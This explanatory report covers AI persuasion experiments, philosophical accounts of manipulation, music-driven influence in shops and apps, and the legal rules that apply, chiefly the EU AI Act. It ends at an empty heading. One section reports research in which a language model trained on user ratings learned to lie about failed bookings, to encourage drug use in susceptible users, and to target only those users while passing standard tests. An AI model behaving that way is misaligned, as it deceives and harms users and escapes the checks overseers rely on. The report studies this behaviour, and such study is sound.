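A widely quoted figure comes from an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, in which 900 people debated a human or a chatbot. According to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), GPT-4 with personal data about its opponent succeeded 64.4% of the time, and its odds of persuading were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such data. The two figures appear to be the same result, because odds of 1.812 to 1 are a probability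 of 64.4%. The comparison changes both the persuader and whether it had personal data, so it can't show how much the data helped.

In the largest experiment, personal data made language models only slightly more persuasive. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models. They tried three ways of using personal information, including people's own explanations of their views. On average, personalising moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points to the 8.3 that a basic instruction achieved.

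Hackenburg and colleagues also tested an optimiser much like the one in the worked example. At each turn, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one that a second model predicted would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points with open models but only about 0.6 with leading commercial ones. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies were too similar for the choice to matter much, as it would be with 100 near-identical lullabies.

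Longer use doesn't seem to make tailoring much more powerful. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some chatbots had access to earlier conversations or to a summary of the person's life and personality. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on tailoring. Tailoring did affect how people shared information and sought advice.

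Hidden persuasion was weaker still when people used a chatbot for their own purposes. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose chatbot. For some, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks their opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in a group that had one openly persuasive conversation.

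The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject come up. Even among people who did receive its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068, perhaps because a passing remark is less convincing than a full discussion. Users who received the hidden persuasion were also slightly more likely to say the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

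Secretly reading a person's body signals looks more powerful, but the evidence is weak. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people in virtual reality headsets argue with a chatbot. In some conversations, the headset secretly sent the chatbot changes in their heart rate and pupil size. Before people learned about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a 7-point scale when it had the signals. Over the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without.

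However, the chatbot that received signals was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Those instructions may have changed its style regardless of the signals, and it did ask fewer questions. A fairer comparison would use a chatbot with the same instructions but another person's heartbeat data. Monroy-D'Croz and colleagues recommend the same kind of control for music driven by brain signals.

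### What carries over to music

The loop works the same way for any medium, but music has advantages over a persuasive chatbot. Velez and colleagues' chatbot could persuade only when a suitable conversation arose, while background music can play for hours without one. Music also contains no claims that a listener might recognise as an argument.

But instrumental music can't present facts and evidence, which worked best for the chatbots. Its effects also fade sooner. In the British experiment, between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month, whereas an emotion caused by music usually lasts less than an hour. A music system would therefore have to produce its effect again each time.

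Tailoring only helps when people respond differently to the same thing. Salvi and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether people do so with political messages. People clearly differ in how strongly they respond to music, as the listeners in Uppsala did, but an optimiser can only tailor its choices if different tracks work reliably on different people. Knowing that a listener reacts strongly to everything doesn't help it choose a track.

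The result of the worked example depends heavily on the size of those specific differences. If the variants' effects on a listener had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.2, 125 hours of testing would gain about 0.03 instead of 0.35. Researchers could measure the true standard deviation by testing the same listeners repeatedly, without building a closed loop.

### When an optimiser learns to manipulate

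An optimiser can end up manipulating people without anyone intending it or even knowing about it, because it selects whatever raises its objective. Suppose a sleep app's objective is minutes listened, and the app stops playing when it detects that the user has fallen asleep. Music that keeps her awake would then score higher than music that helps her sleep.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger and colleagues (2020) examined when such systems act to change their users. A recommender can raise its score by finding songs that people like, but also by changing what people like or by driving away those who are hard to please. Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether changing users would raise the score, whether the system could learn this from its training, and whether it actually changes them. Training a system to maximise only its score on the next response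 can keep it from learning to change users. But a system may behave well in a test only because it lacked the training or ability to find the incentive.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) describes a way to check for this before release. The method predicts how a recommender would change users' preferences and compares this with changes its designers consider safe, such as those that random recommendations would cause. In simulations, penalizing recommenders for other changes kept users' preference shifts much closer to the safe ones. This is harder with real people, because nobody can observe their preferences directly. A listener who plays more and more slow piano music may have discovered that she likes it, or may just be accepting what the app plays.

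Systems can also learn to treat a few susceptible people differently from everyone else. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because they couldn't see the error and rated the false answer higher. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and other harmful habits in users who approved of such encouragement.

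Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such advice, the model learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with the rest. Adding safety examples to the training did little to stop this. Filtering out bad conversations with another model worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

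These users were invented, and the researchers had written the susceptible ones to sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to spot. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier experiments with real people didn't track how often models use manipulative tactics. Hackenburg and colleagues did find, in work with real people, that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their factual claims less accurate, although nobody had told the chatbots to mislead.

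A music system has less information than a chatbot that can read someone's life story, but it could still identify susceptible listeners from their behaviour. A gambling site that optimised its music for time spent gambling could learn that one kind of track keeps a few people gambling late at night, and play it only to them.

An average across all players would almost completely hide an effect that occurs in only a few of them. If the music had an effect of 0.5 standard deviations on 2% of players and none on the rest, the average effect would be 0.01 standard deviations. An auditor would need about 157,000 people in each group to detect it. If the auditor already knew which players were susceptible, testing only them would require 63 in each group.

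## When does steering a listener become manipulation?

None of the main definitions of manipulation covers a focus app that someone chose and that does what it promises. A gambling app that adapts its sounds to keep a losing player betting is almost certainly manipulative. Philosophers disagree about many cases in between, including slow music in supermarkets. Some look for influence that is hidden from the listener, and others for a bad intention or a bad result.

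Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them only one acceptable option. Background music is neither, since a slow song doesn't give a shopper a reason to stay and doesn't stop her from leaving. But a lot of harmless influence is also neither, such as dressing up for a job interview, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). A definition of manipulation therefore has to explain why playing slow music to shoppers might be worse than dressing up for an interview.

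### Influence that people can't see

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as deliberately influencing someone's decisions in a hidden way, by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to understand their own decision. The weaknesses include mental shortcuts that almost everyone uses and an individual's particular fears or money troubles.

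In their example, a psychiatrist's advert is harmless on a health website, where visitors are looking for a doctor. It becomes manipulative if the psychiatrist shows it to people he suspects are depressed, and only at the times of day when they probably feel worst.

Susser and colleagues think manipulation does some harm even when it makes people better off, because manipulated people act for reasons they can't recognise. They accept that a large enough benefit, such as saving a life, could outweigh the harm. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that researchers have to test whether manipulative technology undermines people's autonomy instead of assuming it does.

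A more basic objection is that people can sometimes see that they are being manipulated. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk discusses a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She can see what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip anyway.

Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the victim notices it. Suppose two customers hear the same slow song and both linger, but one has read about Milliman's supermarket experiment. On that view, only the other customer would be manipulated. Klenk worries that governments would then teach shoppers to be more alert instead of restraining shops.

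Susser and colleagues treat the attempt to hide an influence as central to manipulation, so a manipulator whose target recognises the influence has tried and failed. This account fits a customer who notices the slow music and hurries up, but it is less convincing for one who knows why the music is slow and stays longer anyway.

### Influence that leads people astray

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers that each have an ideal setting. Ideally, her beliefs are true and relevant to the matter at hand, her strongest desire is to do what she thinks she has most reason to do, and her emotions fit the situation. Manipulating her means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. This doesn't require hiding anything, so openly tempting someone to break a diet can be manipulation.

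The ideal settings are those the influencer believes are right for the other person. Noggle wanted manipulation to work like lying, and someone who says something false isn't lying if he believes it. The same technique can therefore be manipulation or not, depending on who uses it. A speaker who describes starving children vividly so that listeners care as much as he thinks they should isn't manipulating them, but he would be if he did it to distract them from an awkward question.

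This account is hard to apply to music, because a mood that comes from music often isn't about anything. A shopper who feels calm for no particular reason hasn't made a mistake. It is easier to ask how the mood affects her desires. If a manager plays music hoping that calm shoppers will want things they don't think they should buy, he is trying to tempt them.

Noggle's account also allows people with strange beliefs to avoid the charge of manipulation. He accepts that an advertiser who uses emotional methods but sincerely believes his message isn't manipulating anyone, though his methods may be wrong for other reasons. A casino owner who honestly thought all-night gambling was good for people could make the same defence. Outsiders would also have to know what the owner believed to tell whether he was manipulating anyone, and Noggle doubts that blame or punishment is a practical way to deal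 with manipulation.

His later "Mistake Account", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, defines manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. Giving in against one's better judgement counts as a mistake, so this version also covers nagging and peer pressure.

### Definitions for software

An optimiser doesn't believe anything about what is good for a listener, and its owners may not know what it has learned. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, therefore look at four features of a system's influence. A relaxation app could have all of them:

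- It has an incentive to change the listener if doing so would raise its score in training, for example because anxious people listen for longer.
- It has intent if it acts on that incentive consistently, in a way that looks like planning. Carroll and colleagues aren't claiming that software has a mind.
- It is covert to the extent that the listener doesn't know how it is trying to change her.
- It does harm if she would have been better off without it.

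They don't say how many of these features make a system manipulative, so the list often can't settle a disputed case. Two of the features, intent and harm, are also hard to measure. Researchers have no agreed test for intent, but if intent were left out, a single harmful track that an app tried at random might count as manipulation. To measure harm, researchers have to decide what would have happened without the app. The listener might have sat in silence, put on the radio or used a rival's app, and each comparison could give a different answer.

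*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommends using incentives, intent and covertness to identify purposeful manipulation, but warns that covertness is a rough guide that sometimes misleads. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) offers a simpler definition, under which an AI system is manipulative if it covertly steers a person's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. This definition suits music well because listeners usually hear the music without knowing its purpose.

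Klenk himself defines manipulation as influence by someone who doesn't care whether his method shows the other person any reason to do what he wants. This requires neither secrecy nor a plan to lead anyone astray. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he calls this attitude indifference, because "careless" made manipulators sound lazy. The definition describes companies that let an optimiser keep whatever works, and describes them well.

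Klenk's definition also covers almost all functional music, since a slow song played in a shop doesn't show customers a reason to buy more. A parent who sings a child to sleep would probably count too. Klenk accepts that manipulation in his sense is often permissible, but then calling something manipulation doesn't settle whether it is wrong.

### Five uses of music

The table applies three of these accounts to the same five cases. The philosophers themselves might disagree with some of the verdicts.

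| Use of music | Susser and colleagues | Noggle | Carroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus app that the listener chose | No | No | No, because she agreed to it |
| Slow music in a supermarket | Probably, if it works | Only if the manager thinks it will tempt people to buy things they shouldn't | Covert but nearly harmless, and only relevant if software chooses the music |
| Upbeat music in an office | Only if staff don't know what it is for | Only if the employer thinks the good mood is unwarranted | Closer to coercion if staff know and object |
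| Gambling app that adapts its sounds to keep a losing player | Yes, if the operator intends it | Yes, if the operator thinks the player should stop | Yes, if the app does it consistently |
| Political video with a soundtrack fitted to the viewer | Yes, if she doesn't know about the fitting | Only if the campaign thinks the emotion is unwarranted | Covert, but people will dispute the harm |

Whether the focus app manipulates its listener depends on what it is actually optimised for. If its maker secretly optimises it for minutes listened, perhaps by never letting the music reach a natural stopping point, the listener hasn't agreed to that, and Susser and colleagues could call it manipulation. For Noggle, the answer would still depend on whether the maker thought longer listening was bad for her.

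Slow music in a supermarket resembles a case that Susser and colleagues discuss, in which a cafeteria puts healthier food at eye level. They consider the food placement plausibly manipulative because it works outside people's awareness, although it may be justified. A shop that slows customers down for its own profit has a weaker justification.

Having to play music at some tempo wouldn't by itself justify the shop in choosing a profitable one, and the shop could also play no music. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about nudges with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview.

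The most obvious complaint about office music is that workers have no say in it and can't leave, and the definitions don't cover this. Workers may know exactly what the music is for. Carroll and colleagues argue that open influence is persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. Coercion seems too strong a word, because workers can still choose to work slowly. They could reasonably object to the music without showing that it manipulates them.

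The gambling app comes closest to manipulation on every account. If it plays winning jingles after bets that lost money, as slot machines do, it is also partly deceptive. It is harder to decide who is responsible if an optimiser found the most effective sounds by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several answers, including that software can manipulate only in a looser sense and that the fault lies with designers who took too little care. An operator who can see that losing players are staying longer, and leaves the software running, can't claim for long to be unaware of the effect.

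The accounts differ most over the political video. A campaigner who honestly fears a flood might add frightening music because he thinks viewers should be afraid. Noggle would treat this like the appeal for starving children, but on his view a cynical campaigner could show the same video and be manipulating people.

Susser and colleagues would ask what the viewer knows. She can tell that the video is political and that the music is frightening, but not that her neighbour's version has a different soundtrack. Benn and Lazar (2021) argue similarly in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* that people might resist tailored adverts if they knew that others were getting a different message. Carroll and colleagues warn that any attempt to say which changes in people's beliefs are harmful will be politically contentious, and judging the effects of a campaign video would be especially so.

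### Cheap music on mood playlists

Spotify's mood playlists show how a company can have a hidden commercial interest in what people hear without any proof that it changes what they do. *The Ghosts in the Machine* (Pelly, 2024), an investigation for Harper's Magazine, began with a 2017 rumour that Spotify was filling popular playlists with stock music under invented artist names, presumably to pay less in royalties.

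Pelly found a Spotify programme called Perfect Fit Content. According to The Fader's *Spotify is populating its playlists with “ghost artists”* (2024), the music came with lower royalty rates, which helped Spotify's profit margins, and was especially common in ambient, jazz and lo-fi hip-hop playlists. MetaFilter's *The Ghosts in the Machine* (2024) quotes Pelly as writing that Spotify had partnerships with production companies and a team of employees who placed the tracks on playlists.

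Mood playlists suited the programme because people pay little attention to them. Pixel Envy's *‘Ghosts’ of Spotify* quotes Pelly's account, based on a source close to Spotify, of the company's internal research. Many users wanted a soundtrack for studying or dinner, and often didn't know which song or artist was playing. Pelly infers that Spotify saw little reason to pay full royalties for music people only half heard.

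Spotify replied that such content is a very small part of its catalogue, which could be true without answering Pelly. In a catalogue of 100 million songs, 100,000 cheap tracks would be only 0.1% of the total but could fill a thousand playlists of 100 songs each. The share of listening on these playlists that goes to such tracks would be more informative.

A listener who put on one of these playlists to relax couldn't tell that Spotify had a financial reason for choosing a track. But she may have relaxed just as well as with a track that cost Spotify more. Pelly's findings don't show that the cheap tracks changed anyone's mood or kept anyone listening. The arrangement looks more like an undisclosed conflict of interest than manipulation, as when a pharmacist recommends the brand with the highest margin. The clearest losers are the musicians whose songs could have filled those places.

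Mack Hagood's *The Perfect Playlist Problem* describes a stronger claim in Pelly's later book, *Mood Machine*, that Spotify is really an advertising company focused on manipulating users to maximise their time on the platform. The book draws on interviews with former employees, industry veterans and artists, according to KQED's *Liz Pelly on Spotify and the ‘Cost of the Perfect Playlist’*. Interviews are good evidence of what a company wanted. Finding out whether its playlists made people listen longer would take experiments that only Spotify could run on its users.

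### Do small effects matter?

One reason not to worry is that music has always moved people, often on purpose. Cinema audiences pay for a film score to frighten them or make them cry, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that playing on emotions in drama isn't wrong at all. The effects of functional music are also mostly small, and a shopper who dislikes the music can leave or put on headphones.

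Benn and Lazar, who are critics of data-driven advertising, accept some of this. They think manipulation is more serious when it is more likely to succeed, and when it leaves the person with a much worse option than she would otherwise have chosen. They conclude that online adverts are not very serious by either measure, because any one advert is unlikely to change what a person does, and the result is usually just that she buys one product instead of another. By that standard, steering someone into buying an extra yoghurt is not very serious either.

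In BBC Science Focus' *AI could create music that can manipulate your emotions*, a composer who used AI-generated melodies to finish Schubert's "Unfinished" Symphony warns that such music could steer people so subtly that they would take the resulting ideas for their own. His main evidence is how one audience in Mexico City reacted in 2019. He also argues that listeners create the emotion themselves, from connections with their own lives. If he is right, it would be hard to steer a whole crowd with one piece, but easier to steer each listener with a system that had learned their connections.

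Benn and Lazar have a more modest concern, which they call stochastic manipulation. An influence that is very unlikely to change any particular person's behaviour may still change what a large group does.

Suppose a campaign shows a video to 10 million voters who are evenly split between two candidates. A fitted soundtrack shifts their inclination towards the campaign's candidate by d = 0.02, the size of the largest effects in Facebook's emotion experiment. If inclination follows a bell curve, the candidate's support rises from 50% to 50.8%. About 80,000 voters switch sides, which changes the gap between the candidates by about 160,000 votes. More than 99% of viewers would vote the same way with or without the soundtrack.

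The 0.02 is an assumption. The effect would also have to last until polling day, whereas moods from music usually fade within the hour. The other campaign can tailor its own soundtracks too, which would cancel out some of the gain. But if the effect were real, it could decide the election for everyone, including people who never saw the video, and being able to switch off the music wouldn't protect them.

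Small purchases don't add up to a collective decision in the same way, so how the losses are spread matters more. Suppose a gambling app's adaptive sounds make a million players lose an average of €10 more each year. If every player loses an extra €10, most won't notice. If the whole €10 million comes from the most susceptible 2%, 20,000 people lose an extra €500 each.

Those players are also the least able to leave. Benn and Lazar say that advertising sways people less when more is at stake. This may not protect a gambler, who can lose €500 one €2 bet at a time without ever making a decision that feels important.

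## What does the law forbid or require to be disclosed?

None of the main laws on AI, advertising or consumer protection requires a shop to tell customers that it has slowed the music to sell more. Companies in several countries must now mark AI-generated audio, and in the European Union they must warn people when software is being used to detect their emotions. The EU also bans manipulation by AI, but only when it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

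### Music on Washington's streetcars

In 1948 the private company that ran Washington's streetcars and buses began testing radio programmes played to passengers through loudspeakers. About 90% of the airtime was music, 5% news and announcements, and 5% adverts. Two passengers, Pollak and Martin, objected, and their case, *Public Utilities Commission v. Pollak*, reached the US Supreme Court in 1952.

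The company earned at least $6 a month from each vehicle with a radio. Its drivers said the music tended to keep passengers in a better mood and made their own work easier. In a survey on board, 76% of passengers were in favour and 14% didn't care. Only 3% still objected when asked to suppose that most passengers wanted the radio. Some of those who complained at the public hearings feared that the broadcasts would lead to thought control.

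An appeals court had sided with the two passengers. In *Pollak et al. v. Public Utilities Commission of the District of Columbia*, Edgerton (1951) held that the adverts and announcements deprived unwilling listeners of their liberty, but left open whether music alone would. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, reasoning that people have less privacy on a bus than at home, and that one objector can't overrule both the other passengers and the regulator. Since music mixed with adverts was lawful, music alone was too.

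Justice Douglas dissented, calling the passengers a "captive audience" because many had no other practical way to get to work. They couldn't turn off the radio, as they could at home, or walk out, as they could in a restaurant. Douglas thought the programmes themselves were harmless, but he feared that a government able to force one kind of programme on people could later force a political one on them. Justice Black accepted the music but said that broadcasting news, speeches or propaganda to passengers would violate the First Amendment. Justice Frankfurter took no part in the case because he was "a victim of the practice".

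Courts and scholars have cited the case more than 1,000 times, as much for the dissent as for the ruling, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. In 1974 the US Supreme Court let a city refuse political adverts on its public transport, and the lead opinion quoted Douglas on captive audiences.

*Pollak* has limited relevance to shops. The US Constitution's free speech and liberty clauses restrict the government, not private companies, so American supermarkets didn't need the ruling to play music. The court considered those clauses only because a government agency had investigated the broadcasts and let them continue. Shoppers can also leave, so they aren't a captive audience in Douglas's sense, though staff come closer to being one.

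### Hidden messages and hidden payments

In 1974 the US Federal Communications Commission announced that subliminal messages on radio and television were against the public interest. It reasoned that broadcasters who use them intend to deceive people, whether or not the messages work. The policy applied only to licensed broadcasters, so it didn't cover the department stores that were mixing anti-theft messages into their background music a few years later.

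European rules have a similar gap. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* explains that the EU's directive on audiovisual media bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications. The directive covers television and video services, but not radio or music streaming.

The British rule is worded more broadly, but it also applies only to broadcasters. Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, forbids techniques that could influence viewers' or listeners' minds without their being "aware, or fully aware" of it. Read literally, the rule could cover frightening music in a television drama, which Ofcom plainly allows.

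American law also requires broadcasters to disclose payments. In the 1950s record companies secretly paid disc jockeys to play their songs, a practice known as payola. Congress responded in 1960 by tightening the rules on sponsorship. If someone pays a station to broadcast a song, the station must say so and name the payer, and employees who accept such money must tell the station.

These rules don't apply to Spotify's playlists, because Spotify isn't a broadcasting station. Even if they did, listeners would learn only that a record company had paid for a song, not whether anyone chose it to keep them listening or put them in the mood to buy.

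### What the EU's AI Act bans

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its first bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation, but only if four conditions are all met:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
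- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. People must become appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and so decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- The result causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban doesn't cover a manager who puts on a slow CD, because she isn't using AI. If software chooses or generates the music, the other three conditions matter.

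The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices list very quiet sounds and sounds masked by other audio as examples of subliminal techniques. Their general description is wider and includes influence that works without people knowing how it affects their decisions. The accordion music's effect on wine buyers who didn't connect it with their choice might fit that description. A court would have to decide whether clearly audible music counts as subliminal.

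Music fits the category of manipulative techniques more easily. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that plays background audio to alter people's moods, perhaps by making them more anxious, and so influences their behaviour enough to cause significant harm. The ban can apply even if nobody intends the manipulation. The Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training, and cites a paper by Carroll and colleagues on recognising manipulation by AI. A company can avoid the ban if the manipulation is incidental and the company took suitable precautions.

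Most functional music would not count as material distortion, because the Commission requires a substantial effect on behaviour and music usually has only a small effect on shoppers. The wine experiment found a much larger effect, but choosing a French wine over a German one harms nobody.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists factors regulators should weigh, including how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether it accumulates and whether it can be undone. A gambling app whose adaptive sounds cost its most susceptible players an extra €500 each a year could therefore violate the Act, even though each bet is small. But a regulator would have to show a plausible link between the sounds and the losses, and the operator holds most of the data needed to show it.

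Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, again only if it is likely to cause significant harm. This ban would apply to an app that targets players because they are poor. Players who simply respond strongly to certain sounds would have to rely on the general ban in Article 5(1)(a).

Lawyers mostly expect these bans to apply to few ordinary businesses. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) considers them unlikely to apply to most standard advertising. The Future of Privacy Forum also describes the threshold as high and partly subjective. Companies that break the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission says such heavy penalties are a reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

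According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission also gives an example of acceptable steering, in which a music service detects users' moods and recommends songs to match while avoiding too much depressing music. This is an easy case because the service limits the songs that might do harm. A service that had learned to keep people sad because sad people listen for longer would be much harder to defend.

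### Reading emotions at work

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes measurements of the face, voice or body. An employer therefore can't use software that reads workers' faces and plays cheerful music whenever they look bored.

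The AI Act's ban covers emotions, which according to its preamble include happiness, anger and excitement, but not physical states such as pain or fatigue. Muzak's Stimulus Progression was meant to counter fatigue, so a modern version that detected tiredness from a worker's posture and played livelier music might be lawful under the Act. Data protection and employment law would still restrict it.

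An employer can also use an optimiser that picks playlists to raise the number of parcels packed per hour, without measuring anyone's body or inferring emotions. The optimiser could still end up choosing music that works by changing workers' moods.

### What the EU requires companies to disclose

Article 50 of the AI Act contains the disclosure duties, most of which began on 2 August 2026. An amending law came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. It gave existing generators more time to start marking their output and postponed the Act's stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the high-risk requirements now start in 2027 and 2028. Those for emotion recognition start in 2027.

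| Duty under the AI Act | Who must comply | Does it cover music? | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are interacting with AI | Makers of AI systems | Only if the system converses or responds directly, as a chatbot does | Yes |
| Mark AI-generated output so that software can detect it | Makers of AI systems | Yes, including instrumental music | Yes |
| Tell people that emotion recognition is in use | Businesses using the system | Yes, if it infers listeners' emotions from their bodies | Yes |
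| Label deep fakes so that people notice | Businesses using the system | Yes, for example an imitation of a real singer | Yes |
| Meet the high-risk requirements for emotion recognition | Makers and users | Yes, for the same systems as the emotion recognition notice | No, from December 2027 |

The marking duty has only just taken full effect. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that generators on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) also exempt anything generated before 2 August, so a shop that filled its library with AI-generated tracks in the spring can keep playing them unmarked.

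Shoppers won't hear the marks, which may be hidden signals in the sound or metadata in the file. The generator's maker must provide a tool that can detect them. In the Commission's view, people receive the information when they decide to check. To do so, a shopper would have to record the music over the noise of the store and find a tool that recognises the mark.

The supermarket usually has no duty to tell her. The European Commission says that businesses that only pass on content made by others are outside these rules, though it encourages them to keep the marks. A business that generates its own music uses an AI system, but it must add a noticeable label only if the result is a deep fake.

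Playlists of existing tracks are also exempt, even if AI picks and orders them, because the software creates nothing new. If a shop plays slow music generated by software, the music needs a hidden mark, but existing recordings picked by software don't, even though both could slow customers down equally.

Content that software generates live and nobody records may also be exempt if marking it isn't technically feasible. To qualify, a company must make people aware that AI is generating the content. This could leave shoppers better informed than a normal hidden mark, which they would have to check for.

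Music that imitates a particular artist can count as a deep fake. The Commission allows a less obtrusive label for art, so that the label doesn't spoil people's enjoyment, and gives AI-generated songs in an existing artist's style as an example. But it says that works made mainly for a functional purpose aren't creative, so a relaxation track in a famous singer's voice might need the ordinary, more prominent label. Gentle string music that doesn't imitate anyone doesn't need a deep-fake label.

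A business that uses emotion recognition must tell everyone exposed to it by the time the exposure begins. A sign at a shop's entrance saying "This store uses emotion recognition" would be enough, since it doesn't have to give the reason or mention the music. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that putting up a sign doesn't make an unlawful system lawful.

Companies can show that they comply with the marking and deep fake rules by following a voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026. Those that don't sign it are expected to explain how their own measures compare. The code doesn't cover notices about emotion recognition. Companies that break the rules in Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

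### Consumer and data protection law

Older EU laws may be more useful against manipulative music than the AI Act, because they don't require significant harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, regulators using the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive need only show that a practice is likely to influence an average consumer's decision in a way the law forbids. The directive applies whether a person or a program picked the music.

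A business breaks this directive if it hides the commercial purpose of a practice, the purpose isn't obvious from the context, and hiding it is likely to change what consumers decide. Slow music in a supermarket is probably allowed, because the supermarket is obviously trying to sell food. The purpose is less obvious if a meditation app finds that certain music makes people more likely to accept a subscription offer and then plays it to them.

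Personalisation makes the directive harder to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the average consumer isn't a very useful benchmark for judging a message designed for one individual. The same problem would arise with a gambling app whose sounds affect only a few players.

American law has a similar general ban on unfair practices, but its test is stricter. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. A shopper can usually avoid a shop's music by leaving.

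The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, comes closest to requiring companies to explain what they are doing. A company that collects personal data must tell people what it will use the data for. The law gives extra protection to health data, which would normally include a heart rate recorded by an app. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

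The Digital Services Act, another EU law, requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have to change those factors. A platform might explain that it considers what someone has played and skipped, without making clear that it is trying to maximise minutes listened. The largest platforms must also offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling the user. These rules cover services that publish what their users upload, so they may not apply to one that streams only its own licensed catalogue.

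The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act. It held a public consultation in 2025 on problems including addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would have to agree on a text before it could become law.

### China, South Korea and the United States

Laws elsewhere mostly deal with whether AI made something, or whether a person is talking to a machine.

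| Place and law | Start date | Is audio covered? | What people can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: rules on labelling AI-generated content | 1 September 2025 | Yes | That AI made the content |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Yes | That AI made the content |
| California: AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, postponed from January | Yes | That AI made the content, if they check for a hidden mark |
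| California: companion chatbot law | 1 January 2026 | Only as part of a chatbot | That they are talking to AI |
| New York: AI companion law | 5 November 2025 | Only as part of a chatbot | That they are talking to AI |
| New York: law on synthetic performers in adverts | June 2026 | No, audio adverts are exempt | That an advert contains an AI-generated performer |

China has the most noticeable labels for audio. A service can add either a spoken notice or a short pattern of sounds that spells "AI" in Morse code, and it must also put a hidden label in the file. Listeners can't learn from the Morse code how the track is meant to affect them.

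South Korea's law requires companies that provide AI services to give clear notice of realistic sounds, images and video that people could mistake for real ones. The rule is more flexible for works of art, and it doesn't apply to a café that plays the results. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

California's law requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to add hidden marks to images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. Providers must also let users choose whether to add a noticeable label.

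In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for companion AI that would bar companies from designing such services to control users' psychology or make them addicted. The rules would govern a system's purpose as well as what its maker must disclose. But the draft covered AI that imitates human personalities and interacts emotionally with people, so it would not apply to instrumental music in a shop.

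### A shop, a focus app and an advert

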